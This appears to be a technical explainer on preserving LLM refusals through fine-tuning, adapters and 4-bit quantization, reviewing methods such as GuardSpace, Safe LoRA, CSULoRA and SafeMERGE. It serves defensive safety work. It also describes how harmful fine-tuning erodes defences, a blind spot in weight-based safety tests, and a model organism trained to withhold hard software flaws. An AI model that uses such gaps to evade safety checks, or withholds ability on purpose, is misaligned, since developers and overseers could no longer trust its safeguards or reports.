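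Longer training does not always do more damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on four models for five epochs, mainly on mathematics, science and reading tasks, and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts after each epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and then rarer. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was worse on average. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, less than one pass through most of these datasets, so they may have measured their models near the worst point. Neither study shows whether refusals also recover during full fine-tuning.

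Some of the apparent damage was a grading error. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the model that graded the answers, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply such as "B" gives no harmful help. Unless someone reads a sample of the answers, an owner using such data could reject a harmless adapter or choose the wrong training method.

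## How to make a trained behaviour last, and how to restore it

The best way to protect a trained behaviour depends on how the model will be changed afterwards, so a developer should list the expected changes before training. The company in the example expects three: the insurer will add an adapter, someone will store the model in 4 bits, and the insurer will later train it on new letters.

The company then needs to know who controls each change. If it runs the insurer's training as a service, it can mix refusals into the letters or limit what the training can change. If the insurer trains on its own machines, the company can offer tools and a test, but the insurer might not use them.

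The next decision is whether the refusal adapter can stay separate, which avoids the rounding losses but slows responses.

A short round of refusal training on the finished model is usually the best option, because it can repair a loss of refusals whatever caused it. The methods below matter most when nobody can do this, for example because the insurer trains last and has no safety data.

### Restricting what later training can change

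Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protect refusals by keeping later updates out of the directions that harmful requests use. The goal of their method, GuardSpace, is to minimize the loss on the new task subject to

‖f(x; W + ΔW) − f(x; W)‖ ≤ ε for every harmful prompt x,

where f is the model's output and ε is a small tolerance. GuardSpace approximates this one layer at a time:

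1. Run a few hundred harmful prompts through the model and collect the inputs to the layer as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Compute C = XXᵀ and find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. These are the directions that none of the collected inputs uses.
3. Put those eigenvectors in the columns of Q and form the projector P = QQᵀ, so that PX = 0.
4. Train an adapter that adds BAPx to the layer's output instead of BAx.

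BAPX stays at zero however training changes A and B. The adapter can still learn from claim letters through directions that the harmful prompts do not use.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in. An ordinary adapter raised harmful answers from 2.4% to 56.0%, while GuardSpace kept them at 3.6% and scored slightly better on mathematics (28.0% against 23.8%). When the mathematics data was clean, the harmful answer rate was 8.8% with the ordinary adapter and 2.8% with GuardSpace. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of W that matter least on harmful prompts, but this contributed little. Without the projector, harmful answers rose to 52.0%.

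The protection is probably not exact even on the collected prompts. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 520 prompts of ten tokens each give 5,200 input vectors, which may leave no direction completely unused. The software would then have to treat very small eigenvalues as zero. The protection also depends on how many prompts are collected. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, but the rate levelled off at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

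GuardSpace needs harmful prompts, but it doesn't need model answers to them. The company could also compute the projectors itself and send them to the insurer, so the insurer would never have to handle the prompts.

### Buffer and reinforce

Some providers train models on data that customers upload and may not know what the data contain. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, designed a defence for these providers that uses three adapters, two of which the provider prepares in advance. The buffer adapter temporarily makes the model comply with harmful requests. The reinforcement adapter learns to restore refusals while the buffer is active, and to keep answering harmless requests.

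During the customer's training, the provider attaches the buffer, freezes it and trains only the customer's adapter, with parameters θ_U, to minimize

−log P(y | x; W, buffer, θ_U)

over the customer's prompts x and answers y. With the buffer attached, the model already predicts harmful answers well, so harmful examples have little left to teach the customer's adapter. The researchers also measured how strongly training pushed against a safety direction in the weights. With the buffer this push was close to zero, even for harmless data.

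Afterwards the provider removes the buffer and combines the other two updates:

W_final = W + ½[ΔW_U + (I − αQQᵀ)ΔW_R].

Here the columns of Q span the output directions of the customer's adapter, and α sets how much of the overlap to remove from the reinforcement update ΔW_R. The next table shows what each part contributed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

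| Method | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Buffer only | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Reinforcement only | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Both, overlap kept | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Both, overlap removed | 8.4% | 77.5% |

Removing the overlap raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points but nearly doubled harmful answers, so a provider that cares most about refusals may prefer to keep the overlap.

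When the customer's data was all harmless, the full method reduced harmful answers from 33.0% to 8.7%. Mixing safety examples into the data did about as well, at 7.9%, though the mathematics score was lower (70.4% against 76.0%). When 30% of the data was harmful, mixing left harmful answers at 50.5%, while the full method kept them at 8.7%. An insurer whose letters contain nothing harmful may therefore need only the simpler remedy of mixing in safety examples.

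Preparing the two adapters took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and combining the updates took 15 seconds per customer. Ham and colleagues warn that the provider must guard the buffer, because anyone who obtained it could remove the model's refusals. They tested models with 4 to 13 billion weights, so the method's effect on much larger ones is unknown.

### Averaging with the original model

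If later training has already weakened the refusals, the simplest repair is to average the trained model with the one it started from. Call the starting weights W₀ and the later update ΔW. Then

(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + ΔW) = W₀ + λΔW.

Averaging therefore scales down the later update. If that update is still in an adapter, the owner can lower the adapter's scale without changing the base model.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on three chat models and four tasks, with three seeds each. They chose λ by task score alone. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on medical conversations had raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 30.1%, and averaging lowered it to 0.3%. When the model was trained on reasoning instead, averaging lowered the share from 4.3% to 0.6%, while the reasoning score rose from 67.8% to 69.2%.

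The gains were smaller on a second set of harmful requests. Before averaging, 12.4% of the reasoning model's answers were harmful; after averaging, 6.4% were, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Averaging had little effect where fine-tuning had done little damage, and in one case it made the model slightly worse. The tests did not include jailbreaks.

Averaging can restore refusals without losing the new skill if side effects fade faster than the trained behaviour, as they did when Zhou and Rodolà diluted adapters that gave bad advice. It worked less well when Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tested a variant that averages all the weights on Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful answers fell only from 22.1% to 17.7%, and the mathematics score fell from 77.0% to 65.7%.

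The reference must be the model that already had the refusals, not the pretrained base.

### Safe LoRA: projecting selected layers

Averaging weakens the later update in every layer, including those that did no harm. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, change only selected layers. For each weight matrix, they take the difference between an aligned chat model and its unaligned base,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

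and use it to project the later update:

ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔW.

They make this replacement only where the cosine similarity between ΔW and ΔW′ is below a threshold τ, reasoning that an update far from the alignment directions is more likely to damage safety.

If V is square and has full rank, the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The exact projection did restore safety in the reported tests, so V must have had less than full rank, at least numerically.

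Their default is a faster formula, which replaces the projection with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

This multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value in that direction, so it is not a true projection. Suppose V is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries of about 0.001 and roughly equal singular values. Then ‖V‖ is about 4.1, every factor is about 0.001, and the operation almost deletes the update. Real alignment differences are spread less evenly across directions, but much of Safe LoRA's effect may still come from switching off the adapter in the selected layers.

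One result fits this explanation closely. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat only on harmful examples, then projected every layer. The repaired model scored 6.34 for general chat quality, compared with 6.31 for the original model, and both complied with 3.03% of harmful requests.

The method is more useful when the adapter has learned something worth keeping. For an adapter trained on dialogue summaries with some harmful examples mixed in, projecting seven layers reduced compliance with harmful requests from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, while the original model scored 34%.

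### CSULoRA: the smallest correction

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace the all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. They find the strongest output and input directions of V, enough to cover 95% of its squared norm, and call the projectors onto them P_L and P_R. These split the later update ΔW₀ into four blocks:

- inside both sets of directions: P_L ΔW₀ P_R
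- inside the output directions only: P_L ΔW₀ (I − P_R)
- inside the input directions only: (I − P_L) ΔW₀ P_R
- outside both: (I − P_L) ΔW₀ (I − P_R).

The corrected update ΔW minimizes

½‖ΔW − ΔW₀‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖ΔW_b‖²,

where the sum runs over every block b except the first. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalizes whatever lies outside the alignment directions. The blocks are orthogonal, so each has its own minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW_b − ΔW₀,b + λ_bΔW_b = 0, and therefore

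ΔW_b = ΔW₀,b / (1 + λ_b).

The first block stays unchanged. For each of the others, the penalty λ_b is the block's squared norm divided by the sum of the first block's squared norm and 5% of the total. If the four blocks hold 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the total squared norm, the divisor is 15% of the total. The penalties are then 1.33, 1.33 and 3.33, and the three penalized blocks keep 43%, 43% and 23% of their strength. No block can shrink below 1/21, or about 5%, of its original strength. A final step reduces the result to the adapter's original rank.

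The researchers tested the correction on adapters trained to follow detailed instructions, with 5% unsafe examples in the data.

| Model and adapter | Compliance with harmful requests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no adapter | 2.7% | 73.6% |
| Uncorrected | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no adapter | 2.5% | 76.5% |
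| Uncorrected | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA kept 60% of the gain in following instructions on Llama and all of it on Gemma. Safe LoRA may have failed on Llama because the researchers left its threshold at the default of 0.5. Each result comes from one seed, and the refusal detector matched phrases without judging whether an answer was harmful.

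For a company that installed refusals with a rank-16 adapter, the difference between its finished model and the pretrained base is a better choice of V than the adapter's update alone, because it also includes all the instruction training. The adapter's update has only 16 output and 16 input directions, so an unrelated update in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would lie almost entirely outside both sets. With the adapter's update alone as V, CSULoRA would shrink the unrelated update to about 5% of its strength and delete most of the insurer's letter-writing skill.

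### SafeMERGE: test each layer, then merge

SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's test but a different repair. It computes

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

for each adapted matrix. Where ρ is below τ, it merges the task update with that of a second adapter trained on refusals:

ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

Djuhera and colleagues trained the second adapter on up to 2,500 safety examples. One such adapter can serve many tasks on the same base model. The table shows results for mathematics (GSM8K) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA), with each cell giving values for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models.

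| Model and task | Task score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7 / 27.4 / 27.0% | 5.0 / 27.8 / 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2 / 72.6 / 72.2% | 5.0 / 12.5 / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8 / 78.2 / 78.5% | 11.3 / 28.3 / 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.4 / 78.8 / 79.0% | 11.3 / 23.5 / 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4 / 70.1 / 72.9% | 18.2 / 25.3 / 8.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 73.6 / 79.6 / 80.3% | 18.2 / 26.0 / 8.5% |
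| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6 / 77.0 / 78.4% | 14.2 / 22.1 / 10.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 73.2 / 78.8 / 79.5% | 14.2 / 20.2 / 11.1% |

SafeMERGE preserved nearly all of the task gain. In six of the eight rows, the repaired model was also safer than the original, so the second adapter added new refusals as well as restoring old ones. Mixing safety examples into the task training worked nearly as well, with 7.5% to 13.7% harmful answers. Llama Guard graded the answers, and its errors on one-word replies may have inflated some of the fine-tuned models' harmful-answer rates. A second grader showed similar trends.

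The best threshold was 0.65 for Qwen-2, 0.7 for Llama-2 and 0.75 for Llama-3.1, so a developer with a new model should try several values.

A serious flaw in the weight-based tests is that ρ stays the same if every entry of ΔW changes sign. An update that exactly reversed the alignment training (ΔW = −V) would therefore get the same score as one that repeated it, and CSULoRA would leave the reversing update almost unchanged. These methods can repair accidental damage, but passing their tests is not evidence that an update is safe.

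The methods need different things from the person who uses them:

| Method | Reference weights | Safety data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Model with the refusals | A few hundred harmful prompts | Control of the later training |
| Buffer and reinforce | Model with the refusals | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, with answers | Control of the later training |
| Averaging | Model before the later training | None | Both sets of weights |
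| Safe LoRA | Aligned and unaligned versions | None | Adapter or full weights |
| CSULoRA | Aligned and unaligned versions | None | Adapter |
| SafeMERGE | Aligned and unaligned versions | 100 to 2,500 examples | Adapter |

Even the methods that need no safety data for the repair need some to test whether it worked.

### Training a behaviour to resist later training

A company that will lose control of the weights has to build in any protection beforehand. Midtraining and replay can help against ordinary later training. Counter-training goes further by simulating the later training during the install. If θ is the current set of weights and θ′ the weights after a simulated round of later training, the developer minimizes

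L(θ) + λR(θ′).

L measures how well the model behaves now, and R measures how badly it behaves after the simulated change. The method therefore looks for weights that preserve the behaviour through ordinary training steps.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (October 2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, used counter-training on a model organism with 35 billion weights, which they had trained to report easy software flaws but withhold difficult ones. They wanted this behaviour to survive later training so that other researchers could practise uncovering it. Before any later training, the model organism reported none of the difficult flaws, while the original model found 71% of them.

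They then trained the models on unrelated chat for 64 steps. Afterwards, the version without counter-training reported 23% of the difficult flaws, and the counter-trained version reported only 3%. The chat answers came from a weaker model, and the same 64 steps reduced the original model's rate to 32%. The version without counter-training had therefore lost most of its withholding, because its rate should be compared with that 32%.

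The counter-trained model still reported at most 14% after 384 steps. At 512 steps it reported 40%, about the same as a model without the behaviour would, and with more training its answers became incoherent. The protection also held for up to 64 steps of training on pirate-style answers, which the simulation had not included. It failed soon after two steps of training aimed directly at the behaviour.

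### Why defences against harmful fine-tuning erode

Someone who wants to remove refusals can choose how long to train. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences against such training. Some try to make harmful behaviour hard to learn, and others try to make the model lose its general ability if anyone trains it to be harmful. All are designed for a limited change, such as a small shift in the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

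The researchers applied six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They continued the same harmful training for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, making 72 defended runs, and trained undefended models the same way. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness (from 0 to 1) and general ability. They plotted both against the amount of training and called the results cost curves.

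Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.37. In most, it rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

Some results look different when read alongside the ability curves. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness on Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with an ability score of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.24 by the end, but ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, so an attacker would gain little from the model.

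Each run used one seed and the same harmful data, and three passes are still a limited attack. The results do not show how well these defences hold up under benign fine-tuning, which is what the insurer would do. But they do give a company that publishes its weights good reason not to rely on any built-in defence to stop a determined attacker.

### A full plan for an 8B model in 4 bits

If the company can train both adapters itself before it ships one 4-bit file to the insurer, it should start from the original 16-bit release of the 8B model. It should train the letter-writing adapter first and the refusal adapter last, so that the refusals fit the model users will get. The marks below are illustrative, and the company should set its own before seeing any results.

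| Step | Measurement | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the 16-bit original | Refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless lookalikes, general ability | A repeat run agrees within 1 point | Fix the grader or settings |
| 2. Train the letter adapter | Letter quality, plus the tests from step 1 | Letters meet the insurer's standard, general ability within 2 points | Change the data or learning rate |
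| 3. Freeze it and train the refusal adapter with both active | All tests, plus a set of jailbreaks | 90% refusals, at least 80% for every kind of request, letters and ability within 2 points, no more than 3 points more refusals of lookalikes | Add examples of whatever failed, including letters or harmless requests |
| 4. Add both updates to the base in 32 bits | All tests, compared prompt by prompt | Same verdict on 98% of prompts | Look for a wrong scale or a skipped matrix |
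| 5. Quantize the sum directly to 4 bits | All tests, run in the insurer's serving software | Retention of 0.9 overall and 0.8 for every kind of request, letters and ability within 3 points | Try another quantizer, then retrain |
| 6. Retest after any later training | All tests | Retention of 0.8 | Average with the shipped model, or retrain refusals |

For step 3, a rank-8 refusal adapter is a reasonable start, since *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* used that rank by default. The training data should include letters and harmless requests as well as refusals, so that the new adapter does not make the model worse at handling either. The company should also simulate the 4-bit rounding during this step if it can.

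The company also runs steps 4 and 5 on a control, which is the model with the letter adapter but no refusal adapter. Suppose that before quantization the control refuses 24% of harmful requests and the model with both adapters refuses 90%. The refusal adapter therefore adds 66 points. After quantization, the full model refuses 75% and the control 20%. Retention is (75 − 24) / 66 = 0.77, which fails. Adjusted retention, which uses the control's rate after quantization, is (75 − 20) / 66 = 0.83. It is higher because quantization also lowered refusals that the adapter did not supply.

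The company first tries GPTQ or another quantizer, using sample texts that include harmful requests as well as letters. If that fails, it can keep the most sensitive layers in 8 bits. Next, it can retrain the refusal adapter with the rounding applied during training, then repeat steps 4 and 5. As a last resort, it can serve the refusal adapter separately and accept slower responses. If no version passes, the company should not ship the model in 4 bits.

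Retention should always be measured against step 3, not the previous step, because losses compound. Three later changes that each kept 90% of the effect would leave only 73%. The tests also need enough prompts in each category. At a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 points for 400 harmful requests but almost 5 points for a single category of 40, which can therefore pass or fail by chance.

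If the insurer supplies a finished letter adapter and nobody can train refusals on top of it, the company instead adds both updates at full strength and runs the step 3 tests. If refusals fail, it keeps the refusal adapter at full strength and lowers the letter adapter's scale to 0.8, then 0.6, until both the refusals and the letters pass. If no scale works, it can try SafeMERGE on the letter adapter, with the refusal adapter as the safe one, and test the result again before quantizing.
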